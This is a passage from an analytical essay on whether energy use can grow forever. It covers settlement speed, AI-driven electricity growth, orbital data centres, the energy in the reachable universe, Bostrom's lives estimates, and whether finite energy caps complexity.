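stars. The yearly growth rate is the number of stars gained in a year divided by the number already reached:

(dN/dt) / N = 3 / t.

Faster ships or a higher density of stars would give the settlers more stars by any given date, but would not raise the percentage growth rate. The number of stars would grow by 3% a year after 100 years, by 0.3% after 1,000 years, and by 0.0003% after a million years. It doubles whenever the time since departure increases by 26%, so the doubling that begins in year 1,000 takes 260 years, and the one that begins in year 100,000 takes 26,000.

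Growth as t³ is also the best case, because the Galaxy is a fairly thin disc. Once settlers had filled its thickness, they could spread only sideways. The number of stars they had settled would then grow as t², and the growth rate would fall as 2 / t.

Nachtrieb and Smith calculate when exponential growth would reach this limit. For energy use to grow at a rate r, the settled sphere's volume has to grow at r and its radius R at r / 3. Its edge therefore has to move outwards at rR / 3, which equals the speed of light c when R = 3c / r. That radius is 300 light years at 1% growth and 20 light years at 15%. Exponential growth would end after about 4,360 years at 1%, 1,970 years at 2.1% and 237 years at 15%. If ships could reach only a tenth of the speed of light, growth at 1% would end 690 years sooner.

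Energy use could keep growing after that, but not by a constant percentage. Supply could keep up with wants that grew no faster than the cube of time until people started running out of stars to reach. Because of the barrier, wants that grew by 1% a year would exceed supply after a few thousand years, even though supply could keep expanding for millions.

### The 15% case

Total energy use has never grown at close to 15% a year for long. Nachtrieb and Smith take that rate from the electricity used by AI, which they put at 1.5% of the world total in 2024, and apply it to all the energy people use, starting immediately. Their estimate of 67 years until boiling depends on this assumption.

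The underlying series covers more than AI. Its caption describes it as the world's data-centre capacity, and data centres also run email, video and ordinary business software. Its growth rate also depends on the period, at 12.7% a year since 2015 but 15% over the last five years.

Nachtrieb and Smith expect AI to use as much electricity as everything else combined by about 2050. Their own numbers give a later date. If AI's share starts at 1.5% and grows at 15% a year while other uses grow at g, the two become equal after

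t = ln(98.5 / 1.5) / (0.15 − g)

years. They report that electricity use has recently grown by 2.9% a year. With g at that rate, the answer is 35 years, or 2059. To get close to 2050, other uses have to stop growing entirely, which gives 2052. With the longer-run 12.7% for AI, the date moves to about 2067.

Applying 15% growth to all energy use from the first year is a bigger leap. The IEA estimates that data centres accounted for about 0.3% of the world's energy use in 2025. Growing at 15% a year, they would take 39 years to reach today's total world energy use, so each date in the 15% column should be roughly 39 years later. Boiling would then be 106 years away instead of 67. If 15% growth did continue, Nachtrieb and Smith would be wrong by only a few decades.

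They also run a simulation in which AI grows at 15% and everything else at 2%. Solar panels cover the land and sea by around 2100, and deuterium runs out in 2200. The simulation seems to leave out waste heat, since the surface would reach 100°C around 2130 by their own formula.

So the 15% case depends on whether a small, fast-growing use can keep its growth rate once it is large. Coal is a discouraging precedent. In the sixty years that impressed Henry Adams, its use grew three times as fast as total fuel use, which could not continue once coal supplied most of the world's fuel. Nachtrieb and Smith list several things that might slow AI down, including electricity prices, more efficient computers and a shortage of human-written text for training, but their model includes none of them and takes the growth rate as given.

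Steven Smith, one of the paper's two authors, works at the rocket company Blue Origin, which GeekWire names among the companies hoping to serve the data-centre market from orbit. The paper calls collecting solar energy in space "the obvious next step" if AI keeps growing. This connection is a reason to examine the choice of 15% closely, but not to doubt the values of k, which anyone can check.

### Why these dates are not forecasts

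An obvious objection to all these calculations is that nobody expects energy use to grow at a steady rate for centuries, and Murphy agrees. On Do the Math, he calls his assumptions "deeply flawed". In his 2022 article, he points out that past growth happened while the population was rising and people were burning a one-time store of fossil fuel. He thinks it is more realistic to expect energy use to peak and then decline, perhaps within decades.

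The calculations prove something narrower: energy use cannot grow by a constant percentage for ever, or even for a few thousand years. They do not show that people will ever come near a physical limit, because growth could fade out first. Suppose the growth rate itself shrinks by a fixed fraction λ each year, starting from r₀. Energy use then rises every year but never passes

D₀e^(r₀ / λ).

World energy use grew by 1.9% a year between 1970 and 2000 and by about 1.4% a year over the past decade. If the growth rate kept shrinking at that pace (λ of about 0.9%), energy use would level off at roughly five times its present level. That is close to what 10 billion people would use if they lived like today's Americans. The waste heat would warm the planet by less than a tenth of a degree. Two averages are far too few to establish such a trend, but extending it is no more arbitrary than assuming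 constant growth of 2.3% a year.

*Projections of Earth's technosphere* also argues against treating the Kardashev sequence as a path that civilizations must follow. Haqq-Misra, Vidal and Profitiliotis reinterpret it as a "luminosity limit", the most starlight a civilization could collect within a region of a given size. From the scale of a planet to that of the universe, this limit rises roughly as the 1.5th power of the region's radius. A region a hundred times wider therefore allows at most a thousand times more energy, much less than the increase in volume would suggest, because most of space is empty.

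Balbi and Lingam compare the luminosity limit with ten scenarios for humanity a thousand years from now, which Haqq-Misra and others built by combining political, economic and technological assumptions and discarding the inconsistent combinations. All ten stay below the limit. In the most frugal, people use a twentieth of today's energy. Eight of the others range from half of today's use to about thirty times as much. Only the remaining scenario passes Type I. In it, artificial intelligences spread through the solar system and energy use grows by 1% a year, reaching about 17,000 times its present level. Using that much energy on Earth would boil the planet. Balbi and Lingam count five of the ten scenarios as having no growth.

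The scenarios are evidence of what careful people find plausible, but not of how likely each outcome is. The authors also acknowledge a bias. Ordinary humans and the Earth's biosphere still exist in every scenario, which rules out any civilization that had heated its own planet until it was uninhabitable. The scenarios do show that a civilization can expand without comparable growth in energy use. In several of them, people work throughout the solar system while using only a few times as much energy as today.

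A civilization that consumes a star's matter directly could exceed the luminosity limit, but it would still face a mass limit, which is the energy equivalent (E = mc²) of all the mass within reach. The Sun will radiate less than a thousandth of its mass as light over its 10-billion-year life, so the mass limit is about 1,500 times higher than the luminosity limit. No one knows how to convert a star's whole mass into usable energy. If someone did, the extra supply would last about another 730 years at 1% growth.

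### Data centres in orbit

Companies have made the first serious proposals to move a large use of energy off the planet. In January 2026 SpaceX asked the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) for permission to launch up to a million satellites to serve as data centres. Its application described the system as a "first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization" (quoted in FCC, *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers*, 2026). The FCC approved the application on 25 November (Marcia Smith, *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers*, 2026). At least eight other companies have similar plans. One of them, Starcloud, has applied to operate 88,000 satellites, according to the American Astronomical Society's page on its comments to the FCC (AAS, 2026).

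A fleet of a million Starmind satellites would be a very small first step towards using the Sun's full output. SpaceX's *Starmind* page gives each satellite an average computing load of 120 kilowatts, and Ars Technica's *How hard is it to build orbital data centers, actually?* (2026) puts the power of the full million at 120 gigawatts. That is more than all the data centres on Earth used in 2025, which averaged 55 gigawatts by the IEA's estimate and 90 by the Energy Institute's. But it is only 0.6% of the world's energy use. The Sun's output is about three million billion times the fleet's power, which would have to double more than fifty times to match it.

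In principle, data centres in orbit avoid the heat problem that comes with beaming solar power to the ground, because they would use the energy in space and send down only information, by laser. Companies want to build them to get more electricity, not to reduce waste heat. SpaceX cites the growing difficulty of finding electricity on Earth, and satellites in the right orbit get sunlight almost continuously. Waste heat from all the data centres now on the ground warms the planet by less than a ten-thousandth of a degree.

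The satellites still have to get rid of their own heat. In a vacuum they can only do this by radiating it, so they are subject to the same Stefan–Boltzmann law as the Earth. A flat radiator at 27°C that gives off heat from both sides needs about 130 square metres to shed 120 kilowatts, and more if sunlight falls on it. That looks manageable for a spacecraft 70 metres across, although the radiator adds to the weight that rockets have to lift.

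Launch capacity and cost are more serious obstacles. Canales (2026), in *SpaceX Won't Put a Million Data Centers in Orbit*, reports that, by SpaceX's own account, its longer-term goal of adding 100 gigawatts a year would take thousands of launches annually. Regulators have so far approved or cleared about 145 a year for Starship, its largest rocket, which has reached orbit twice. In four independent cost models, computing in orbit costs from one and a half to more than three times as much as computing on the ground. Canales expects a pilot fleet at most. He used to work for Viasat, a satellite company that opposed the licence, but the commission's schedule also requires little at first. SpaceX must have one satellite in place by November 2033, a tenth of the fleet by 2035 and all of it by 2040.

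## How much energy the reachable universe holds

A complete Dyson swarm would capture the light of one star. Spacecraft leaving Earth now could in principle reach about 10²⁰ more stars. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the resources of the region they could reach humanity's cosmic endowment. In "Astronomical Waste" (2003) he calculated that a small part of this region could sustain 10³⁸ human lives per century. In *Superintelligence* (2014) he put the total for the whole region at 10⁵⁸ lives or more.

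Even with totals this large, whether energy is unlimited in practice depends on how much each life uses, which is only implicit in Bostrom's totals. It is also not obvious why there should be a total at all, since space may well be infinite.

### Why the supply is finite

An infinite universe could contain infinite energy, but people could use only the part they can reach. In *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021), the philosopher Toby Ord calculates how large that part is. It is limited because nothing travels through space faster than light and the space between distant galaxies is expanding at an accelerating rate.

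Let a(t) be the distance between two far-apart galaxies at time t, divided by the distance between them today. In a short time dt a light signal crosses c dt of space. On a map drawn to today's scale, where the galaxies stay put and only the scale changes, it advances by just c dt / a(t). The farthest it can ever get, starting now, is

D = ∫₀^∞ c dt / a(t).

If a(t) grew no faster than in proportion to time, this sum would have no limit, and light could eventually reach any galaxy. In the standard model of cosmology, a(t) grows much faster because dark energy, an unknown form of energy that fills all of space, pushes the expansion towards exponential growth, with distances doubling every 12 billion years. For a purely exponential a(t) = e^(Ht), the sum is c / H, or 17.3 billion light years. The expansion is not yet purely exponential, and Ord's numerical answer is 16.5 billion light years.

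The sphere of that radius holds less than 5% of the galaxies that astronomers can see in principle. Heyl (2005), in *The Long-Term Future of Space Travel*, calculated the path of an accelerating rocket and found nearly the same boundary. He expressed it as a redshift, which measures how much the expansion of the universe has stretched a galaxy's light. A rocket could reach galaxies that now have a redshift of up to 1.7, or up to 0.65 if the crew were to return. Ord's limit for a one-way trip at the speed of light is 1.8.

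Ord calculates that the reachable region loses about three galaxies a year, or one part in 5 billion of the total. Waiting a million years before setting out would put 0.02% of the region out of reach, and waiting a billion years, 20%. After about 150 billion years nobody could leave the Local Group, the 55 or so galaxies that gravity holds together with our own. Stars also burn their fuel whether or not anyone collects the light. If a typical star shines for 32 billion years, as Bostrom assumes, this wastes one part in 32 billion of the fuel each year, less than the share lost to the expansion of the universe. Both losses are tiny over the few thousand years in which exponential growth would reach the limit set by the speed of light.

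How much energy people could reach depends on what dark energy is. Cosmologists describe it with a number w, its pressure divided by its energy density. A value of −1 means its density never changes, and any value from −1 up to −1/3 leaves a finite number of galaxies within reach. Ord reported in 2021 that measurements put w within about 10% of −1. If w were above −1/3, travellers could reach as many galaxies as they liked, but they might not gain unlimited energy, because most matter may have decayed by the time they arrived. If w were below −1, the expansion would eventually tear apart galaxies, planets and atoms, and people would have less time to use the energy they had.

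Dark energy might also make the third premise false. Its density stays the same as space expands, so the total amount keeps growing. Ord points out that it would far exceed every other source if anyone could extract it, but nobody knows how to do that, or whether physics allows it. In *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* (2000), the physicists Krauss and Starkman conclude that if w is −1, every civilization must eventually end. They mention one possible escape, which is that very strong gravity might open a route to other regions of space or to newly formed universes.

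### What lies inside the boundary

Ord counts about 20 billion galaxies in the reachable region and puts their combined starlight at 4 × 10⁴⁶ watts. That is 2 × 10³³ times the 19 terawatts people use today. The region's total energy, including the energy equivalent of all its mass, is about 10⁷⁰ joules.

Most of the 10⁷⁰ joules is probably useless. Dark energy accounts for 69% of it. Ninety-eight percent of the matter is either dark matter, which barely interacts with anything, or gas spread so thinly between galaxies that collecting it may be impossible. Stars contain most of what remains, but they turn less than a thousandth of their mass into light. By Ord's figures, less than 0.001% of the matter will ever become starlight, or at most about 3 × 10⁶⁴ joules.

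A civilization could get more energy from matter by dropping it towards black holes than by collecting starlight. The matter heats up as it spirals in and radiates 5.7% of its mass as energy, at least 57 times the share that a star radiates. If energy use grows 1% a year, 57 times as much energy sustains that growth for only another 400 years.

The top of Ord's range for the number of stars, 10²¹ to 10²³, looks too high. He gives their average mass as half the Sun's, and 10²³ such stars would weigh as much as everything in the region, including dark energy. The 2% of matter that is neither dark matter nor intergalactic gas is enough for about 6 × 10²⁰ stars. Bostrom's figure of 2 × 10²⁰ fits this better.

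People also couldn't use all of the region's energy in one place. Travellers could reach the far edge but never return or send anything back. Round trips are possible only within half that radius, which holds about 2 billion galaxies. In *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017) estimate that if a civilization tried to bring together the matter it could reach, burning some of it as fuel to overcome the expansion, about 35% of the mass would be left. They estimate that only 7.7% would be left if settlers spread out at the speed of light, because the colonies would have more expansion to overcome. A single person or city that wanted ever more energy would therefore run out long before the region as a whole did.

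### The energy cost of getting there

Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, calculate that reaching other galaxies would take a trivial amount of energy compared with what those galaxies contain, so it would barely reduce these totals. Their plan starts with robots that take Mercury apart and build a Dyson swarm of solar collectors from the pieces. Each new collector powers more mining, so the work speeds up and uses up the planet in 31 years. The swarm then powers launchers, such as long electromagnetic guns, that fire probes directly at every galaxy within range. On arrival, a probe slows down with a rocket and releases a 30-gram machine, which builds copies of itself out of an asteroid.

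The paper covers three kinds of rocket for slowing down. The last column shows how long the Sun would take to supply the energy, allowing for losses in the collectors and launchers.

| Rocket | Speed (share of light speed) | Mass of each probe | Galaxies targeted | Launch energy | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 50% | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 1.1 × 10²⁹ J | 30 minutes |
| Fusion | 80% | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 1.4 × 10³⁰ J | 6 hours |
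| Antimatter | 99% | 5 kilograms | 4.1 billion | 5.3 × 10²⁹ J | 2.3 hours |

Six hours of the Sun's output would meet the world's energy use for nearly 14 billion years at today's rate, but it is a negligible fraction of 10⁶⁴ joules.

The 30-gram machine is the boldest assumption. Armstrong and Sandberg base it on the acorn, which weighs about a gram and builds a tree. They also calculate that launching 500-tonne machines, based on a cautious 1980 design, would take between 754 and 11,400 years of sunlight, which hardly reduces the endowment. A more serious doubt is whether any machine would still work after travelling between galaxies for millions or billions of years. Ord thinks this would take very impressive engineering, and that such journeys would be particularly difficult for flesh-and-blood humans.

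Speed affects the size of the endowment much more than launch energy does. The expansion of the universe slows a coasting probe relative to the galaxies it passes, so one launched at half the speed of light travels only 4 billion light years. Ord calculates that ships that maintained that speed by stopping along the way and accelerating again would get twice as far, giving them eight times the volume to settle. At a steady 10% of light speed, settlers could reach only a thousandth of the matter that light can reach. Armstrong and Sandberg count 4.1 billion reachable galaxies and Ord counts 20 billion, partly because they assume different speeds and partly because Armstrong and Sandberg include only bright galaxies.

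### Bostrom's estimate of 2003

In "Astronomical Waste" Bostrom wanted to know how many lives are lost for every century that people put off settling space. He limited himself to the Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxy groups that includes our own, and assumed that settlers would run human minds on computers. The calculation has four steps:

1. The supercluster contains about 10¹³ stars.
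2. Each star can power 10⁴² computer operations a second, which makes 10⁵⁵ in all.
3. A human brain performs about 10¹⁷ operations a second or fewer, so 10³⁸ minds could run at once.
4. If each lives for a century, a century of delay costs 10³⁸ lives.

That is about 3 × 10²⁸ lives a second, which Bostrom rounds to 10²⁹. For readers who doubt that a computer could support a mind, he also gives an estimate for biological humans. If each star supported 10¹⁰ of them, 10²³ people could be alive at once, and each second of delay would mean more than 10¹³ fewer lives.

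Bostrom also cites a much higher figure, 10⁴⁶ lives per century, based on the rate at which entropy is increasing in the supercluster. He does not use it because it assumes that people could put all of the lost energy to work, and no known technology comes close to doing that.

Bostrom argues that anyone who wants as many good lives as possible should care most about preventing extinction, rather than about speed, because galaxies last for billions of years and a delay of a few decades wastes very little. Ord's later figures support the claim that the loss is small, since even a delay of 10 million years would put only 0.2% of the region out of reach.

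### Bostrom's estimate of 2014

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom extended the calculation to the whole reachable universe, for as long as stars will shine. He also worked out how much computing a star's energy output could power.

| Step | Value |
|---|---|
| Stars within reach at 50% of light speed | 6 × 10¹⁸ |
| Stars within reach at 99% of light speed | 2 × 10²⁰ |
| Power of a Sun-like star | 10²⁶ watts |
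| Operations per second from one star | 10⁴⁷ |
| Operations per second from all of them | 10⁶⁷ |
| Time for which a typical star shines | 10¹⁸ seconds |
| Operations in total | 10⁸⁵ |
| Operations to run one mind for 100 years, at 10¹⁸ a second | 10²⁷ |
| Lives | 10⁵⁸ |

People usually quote only the last results. *Superintelligence 8*, an online guide to the chapter, gives just the 10⁸⁵ operations and the 10⁵⁸ lives.

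The star counts are sound, although Bostrom's notes mislabel a density. They give the density of ordinary matter as 9.9 × 10⁻³⁰ grams per cubic centimetre, but that figure also includes dark matter and dark energy. Ordinary matter makes up a little under 5% of it. Bostrom assumes that a tenth of ordinary matter is in galaxies, that 80% of this is in stars, and that the average star has 0.7 times the Sun's mass. Combining these assumptions with the density of ordinary matter and Armstrong and Sandberg's distances gives 2.2 × 10²⁰ stars reachable at 99% of light speed and 6.1 × 10¹⁸ at 50%, so Bostrom evidently used the right density in his calculation.

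The number of operations per star comes from the Landauer limit. At room temperature, 10²⁶ watts is enough for up to 3.5 × 10⁴⁶ bit erasures a second, or 10⁴⁷ to the nearest order of magnitude. A star's power multiplied by its lifetime is 10⁴⁴ joules, close to what the Sun will radiate. For 2 × 10²⁰ stars, the total is 2 × 10⁶⁴ joules, which agrees well with the ceiling of 3 × 10⁶⁴ joules from Ord's figures.

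Bostrom also estimates how many biological humans could live. If a tenth of the stars have a habitable planet, and each of these planets supports a billion people for a billion years, about 10³⁵ people could live for a century each. Settlers could raise this to 10⁴³ by living inside O'Neill cylinders, large rotating habitats built from the material of uninhabitable planets.

### Why the two estimates of a star's computing power differ

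The estimated number of operations per star rose from 10⁴² in 2003 to 10⁴⁷ in 2014 because the two estimates assume different hardware. In another 2003 paper, *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, Bostrom takes 10⁴² from a rough estimate for a computer with about the mass of a large planet. The later figure assumes enough hardware to use all of the star's light.

A planet-mass computer working at the Landauer limit at room temperature would need only 3 × 10²¹ watts to perform 10⁴² operations a second, less than a thirty-thousandth of the 10²⁶ watts that Bostrom allows per star. Alternatively, the computer could use the star's whole output, using about 35,000 times the Landauer minimum for each operation. Arbital's encyclopedia entry *Cosmic endowment* interprets the figure of 10⁴² operations a second in this second way, as what a star surrounded by solar panels could power. Either way,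 the 2003 estimate leaves far more room for better engineering than the 2014 estimate, which leaves almost none.

Arbital estimates 10⁵⁴ years of human life, using the older figure of 4 × 10²⁰ stars for the whole reachable region and assuming that each shines for a billion years. Bostrom's estimate of 10⁵⁸ century-long lives equals 10⁶⁰ years. Most of the gap between the two comes from the operations per star. Arbital also makes a small arithmetic mistake. It gives 10²⁵ minds per star, but its allowance of 10¹⁶ operations a second per mind would give 10²⁶.

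Bostrom calls both of his totals minimums. This is fair for the 2003 total, which leaves out everything beyond one supercluster and assumes only machines that engineers had already outlined. The 2014 total is a minimum in some respects, because it counts only starlight as a source of energy and assumes computers that run at room temperature and erase information at every step. Colder or reversible computers could do far more with the same energy.

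Other assumptions in the 2014 estimate make the total larger. At half the speed of light, the same steps give 6 × 10⁸³ operations, so "at least 10⁸⁵" holds only for ships that travel at nearly the speed of light. The estimate also assumes computers about a billion times more efficient than today's. Bostrom counts a full lifetime of light from every star, but Ord calculates that half of the reachable galaxies would each take more than 30 billion years to reach, even at light speed. By then, most of today's Sun-like stars will have burned out. New stars will have formed and small red dwarfs will still be burning, so the total would be smaller but still far from zero.

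### From a milliwatt to a whole star

Bostrom's totals are so large partly because he gives each mind so little energy. In the 2014 estimate, a star producing 10²⁶ watts powers 10²⁹ minds, or one milliwatt each (nearly three without rounding). The average person today uses 2,300 watts, about two million times as much. In the 2003 estimate, a star powers 10²⁵ minds, so each would have at most 10 watts, half of what a human brain uses.

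Bostrom's 2003 estimate for biological humans allows far more energy per person. Ten billion people sharing a star's 10²⁶ watts would have 10¹⁶ watts each, about 500 times what the whole world uses now. He must have based the population on some other limit, such as living space.

In all these cases the use per person stays fixed and the number of people grows. The argument about unlimited wants also works the other way round, with the same number of people each using more. If world energy use per person kept rising from 2,300 watts at its average rate for 1800–2000, about 0.75% a year, one person would need the Sun's whole output of 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts after

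t = ln(3.8 × 10²⁶ / 2,300) / 0.0075 ≈ 7,100 years.

Ten billion people would need it after about 4,100 years. The next table shows how many people the Sun and the reachable universe could each support at once at different levels of energy use, assuming Ord's figure of 4 × 10⁴⁶ watts for the reachable universe.

| Power per person | Example | People the Sun could support | People the reachable universe could support |
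|---|---|---|---|
| 1 milliwatt | Emulated mind in Bostrom's 2014 estimate | 4 × 10²⁹ | 4 × 10⁴⁹ |
| 2,300 watts | Average person today | 2 × 10²³ | 2 × 10⁴³ |
| 10 kilowatts | Average American today | 4 × 10²² | 4 × 10⁴² |
| 19 terawatts | After about 3,000 years of growth at 0.75% | 2 × 10¹³ | 2 × 10³³ |
| 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts | After about 7,100 years of growth at 0.75% | 1 | 10²⁰ |

After about 13,300 years, a single person would need all the starlight in the reachable universe. Nobody could ever collect it, because most of the energy could not get back to one place and even the nearer part would take billions of years to arrive at the speed of light. This supply is enormous for anyone content with a fixed amount of energy, but small for anyone whose use keeps growing exponentially, even at a rate that people of the past two centuries would hardly have noticed from year to year.

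The figure of 7,100 years depends on the assumed growth rate and, like the dates for boiling the oceans, is not a forecast. At the slower rate of 1970–2000, about 0.3% a year, one person would need the Sun's output after about 18,000 years.

It is also unclear what one person could do with a star. In "Astronomical Waste", Bostrom observes that extra resources do little for people today once they have met their basic needs, and that Bill Gates does not seem dramatically better off than many people of modest means. But he thinks future technology might let people use resources to expand their minds and live far longer. The milliwatt would run one ordinary human mind. A mind performing a million times as many operations would use a kilowatt, and it could keep expanding until it had used up all the resources it could reach.

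### What the estimates take for granted

Human lives are an odd unit for measuring a future that might contain very different beings. Digital minds might never die, or might copy themselves or merge until nobody could count them. In an encyclopedia entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people who want to do as much good as they can, Pablo (2022) replies that "humans" is only a convenient unit and implies nothing about which beings matter morally. That seems reasonable for energy, since Ord's figures in watts and joules don't depend on counting lives. The choice of unit would matter more for adding up happiness, because counting in human lives suggests a precision that nobody has.

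A computer may never be able to run a human mind, or may need much more power to do it than Bostrom assumes. Either would reduce the number of lives the available energy could support, but not the amount of energy. Bostrom's 10¹⁸ operations a second is a guess about how much of the brain's detail a computer has to reproduce. Arbital allows 100 operations a second for each synapse, the junction between two nerve cells, but describes that as probably too few. If each mind took a million times more computation, it would use one to three kilowatts, about as much as a person today, and the total would fall from 10⁵⁸ lives to 10⁵². Today's computers would need a megawatt or more to perform the original 10¹⁸ operations a second. If computers cannot run minds at all, Bostrom's estimates of 10³⁵ and 10⁴³ biological lives still apply.

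Bostrom also assumes that no other civilization will claim part of the region, which is a large assumption given how many stars it contains. The physicist Olson (2016), in *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization*, calculates that any civilization astronomers saw spreading between galaxies would almost certainly limit how far ours could expand. Rivals would leave Earth's descendants with a smaller supply, but any smaller supply would also be finite, so the third premise would stand. If energy use grew at 0.75% a year, it would reach the limit about 900 years sooner with a supply a thousand times smaller.

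## Whether finite energy puts a ceiling on complexity

A finite supply limits how much energy people can use, but it may not limit how complex their societies, machines or minds can become. That depends on what complexity means, and there is no agreed measure of it. As Solis notes in *Reexamining “Free Energy Rate Density” as a Complexity Metric* (2023), the physicist Seth Lloyd has collected more than 40 measures. Three meanings are clearly connected to energy: the power flowing through each kilogram of a system, the amount of organization in a society, and the amount of computing a mind or machine can do.

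It also matters whether a ceiling applies to a rate or to a total. Someone with unlimited time can still have unlimited thoughts if only the number per second is limited, but a limit on the total number of thoughts ends growth permanently, however slowly people approach it.

### Energy rate density

Eric Chaisson, who calculated when waste heat would warm the Earth by 3°C, measures complexity by energy rate density. This is the power P flowing through a system divided by its mass M:

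Φₘ = P / M.

Chaisson reasons that every ordered system needs a flow of energy to stay ordered. A star without fusion would collapse, and a person without food would die. Ranking systems by total power would put any star far above any flower, so he divides power by mass. *The Natural Science Underlying Big History* (Chaisson, 2014) gives values in ergs per second per gram, and 10,000 of these units equal one watt per kilogram.

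| System | Ergs per second per gram | Watts per kilogram |
|---|---|---|
| Milky Way | 0.1 | 0.00001 |
| Sun | 2 | 0.0002 |
| Plants | 1,000–10,000 | 0.1–1 |
| Animals | 3,000–100,000 | 0.3–10 |
| Human body | 20,000 | 2 |
| Human brain | 150,000 | 15 |
| World society | 500,000 | 50 |
| Jet aircraft | about 10,000,000 | about 1,000 |

The figure for the Sun follows from its output of 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts and its mass of 2 × 10³⁰ kilograms, which give 0.00019 watts per kilogram, or about 2 ergs per second per gram. For society, Chaisson divides the world's energy use by the mass of everyone's bodies. At 2,300 watts per person and an average weight of 50 kilograms, counting children, the result is 46 watts per kilogram, or 460,000 ergs per second per gram. He gets 500,000 because he uses 2,600 watts per person.

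Average body weight changes little, so Chaisson's figure for society is essentially power per person in other units. Chaisson (2013), in *Future Evolution*, puts power per person at 0.2 kilowatts for hunter-gatherers and 12.5 for people in the most energy-intensive countries today. By this measure, a country becomes simpler whenever its energy use per person falls. American use per person fell by about a sixth between 1973 and 2019, but Americans took up personal computers, mobile phones and the internet over the same period, and few people would say their society became less complex.

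Society's high rank also depends on leaving out the mass of buildings, roads and vehicles. Chaisson compares this to leaving out clothes when calculating the value for a human body. But clothes use no energy, whereas machines and buildings use most of the 2,300 watts. Counting ten tonnes of machines and buildings per person would lower society's value to about 2,300 erg per second per gram, in the range of plants.

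The best-known objection is that jet engines score higher than brains. Chaisson's figure for a Boeing 747 is 27 million. His stated inputs, 110 megawatts and 180 tonnes, give only 6 million, but even that is 40 times the value for a human brain. Some historians, notably Fred Spier, conclude that the complexity of built things differs in kind from that of natural ones. Chaisson rejects the distinction because people and their machines are part of nature too. He accepts that a jet may be a hundred times more complex than a thinking mammal. He argues that no human body can fly or compute very fast, but he does not claim that machines are more intelligent.

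This reply is consistent, but Solis points out that Chaisson never tests the measure against an independent standard, so the only evidence that a high-scoring system is complex is the score itself. In an earlier book, Chaisson gave a 1990s Pentium II chip a value of about 100 billion, nearly 700,000 times that of the brain. He also gave one soil bacterium 10 million and the average plant 900. Chaisson treats such cases as the outliers that any broad trend will have. Solis's other criticism, that the measure counts all the energy a system uses, including what it wastes, is harder to answer. A chip redesigned to do the same work on half the power would count as half as complex.

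Even if we accept the measure, a finite energy supply doesn't cap it. A system of mass M that runs for a time t uses

E = Φₘ × M × t.

A fixed energy supply E limits only the product of energy rate density, mass and time. People could reach any energy rate density by making the system small enough or running it briefly enough. Chaisson (2015), in *Energy Flows in Low-entropy Complex Systems*, does propose a ceiling for each kind of system, since too little energy cannot sustain it and too much destroys it. That ceiling limits a rate, so it would be the same even if the supply were infinite. He also finds that the values for many kinds of system rise steeply and then level off. *An Economy Viewed as a Far-from-Equilibrium System* interprets the levelling as a system reaching its carrying capacity, after which growth stays slow until evolution or culture produces a new type. Some series have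 not levelled off yet, such as American fighter jets, for which Chaisson's values rise from 26 million to 82 million over five generations.

### Tainter's falling returns

The anthropologist Joseph Tainter uses "complexity" in something closer to its everyday sense, to mean how many different roles and institutions a society has and how far they organize what people do. In *Social complexity and sustainability* (2006), he argues that societies become more complex mainly by solving problems. Faced with an invasion or a food shortage, they add officials, specialists, rules and technology, because this usually works. Each addition takes energy, labour or money to maintain. People start with the solutions that need the fewest resources, so later ones bring less benefit for the same amount. Eventually further complexity takes more resources than its benefits justify, and the society has little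 left over to deal with the next shock. It may then collapse, which for Tainter means losing much of its complexity quickly.

American dairy farming between 1850 and 1910 is one of his measured cases. Farmers extended milking into the winter, fed their cows better and kept them cleaner. Each cow's annual yield rose by 50%, but output per unit of labour fell by 17.5%, so farmers were putting about 80% more labour into each cow.

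Tainter's best-known case is Rome. For centuries, captured wealth paid for its conquests. Once expansion stopped, emperors had to pay for the army and administration from yearly taxes, mostly on farming. They debased the coinage and later raised taxes to support a larger army, which weakened the farmers. In *Energy, complexity, and sustainability*, Tainter (2011) takes Rome as evidence that complexity compels people to use more energy, and that they don't become complex simply because they have energy to spare.

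If he is right, the argument about unlimited wants does not depend on wants being unlimited. People whose wants never changed could still need more energy in each generation just to keep what they had.

Tainter doubts that societies will choose to simplify. He expects them to keep adding complexity and using more energy, because people like the comforts complexity brings, powerful groups benefit from it, and societies lack alternatives. He counts simplification as one of three long-run outcomes, alongside collapse and continued growth on new energy. But his main example is the Byzantine Empire, which had little choice but to simplify its army and administration in the seventh century after losing its richest provinces.

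Tainter's critics mostly accept that organization requires energy, but dispute what follows from that. Ecosophia's *How Civilizations Fall* argues that if losing complexity restored good returns, Rome should have recovered after its first retreat. Instead, Rome declined over about 310 years in a series of crises, each of which left a simpler society that was stable for a while and then failed. The farming writer Gunnar Rundgren, in Resilience's *Complexity, energy, people and inequality* (2025), doubts that most complexity comes from solving real problems. He also finds it inconsistent that Tainter recommends more complexity and more energy while thinking that scientific research already yields falling returns.

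Tainter allows that innovation can postpone falling returns. *Computing, Complexity and Degrowth* (2025) points out that he based his theory on societies far smaller than today's global economy, so it may not apply today. *A dynamic network model of societal complexity and resilience* (2021) acknowledges that evidence on how social complexity changes over time is scarce. Bardi, Falsini and Perissi (2018) offer a model instead in *Toward a General Theory of Societal Collapse*. They treat a society as a chain of energy stocks and use the size of its "bureaucracy" to represent complexity. The model supports Tainter's falling returns, though only some of its declines are fast enough to call collapses. It shows that his account is coherent, but it is not evidence about what happened in Rome.

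Tainter conjectures that complexity reaches a ceiling when one more unit of organization takes more resources than its benefits justify. This ceiling does not depend on the total energy within reach, so a society could hit it while most of its sunlight went unused. Cheaper energy would raise the ceiling, so a finite supply matters only once people run out of new sources.

### How fast matter can compute

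For computing, physics gives firmer limits. In 2000 Seth Lloyd calculated the most that any computer of a given mass could do. A computation is a series of changes from one distinguishable state to another, and quantum mechanics limits how quickly a system can make them. A system with energy E can perform at most

4E / h

operations a second, where h is Planck's constant, 6.6 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. If E includes the energy equivalent of its mass, a one-kilogram computer has 9 × 10¹⁶ joules and could perform about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. Bostrom's estimate for a computer using a whole star's light is 10⁴⁷.

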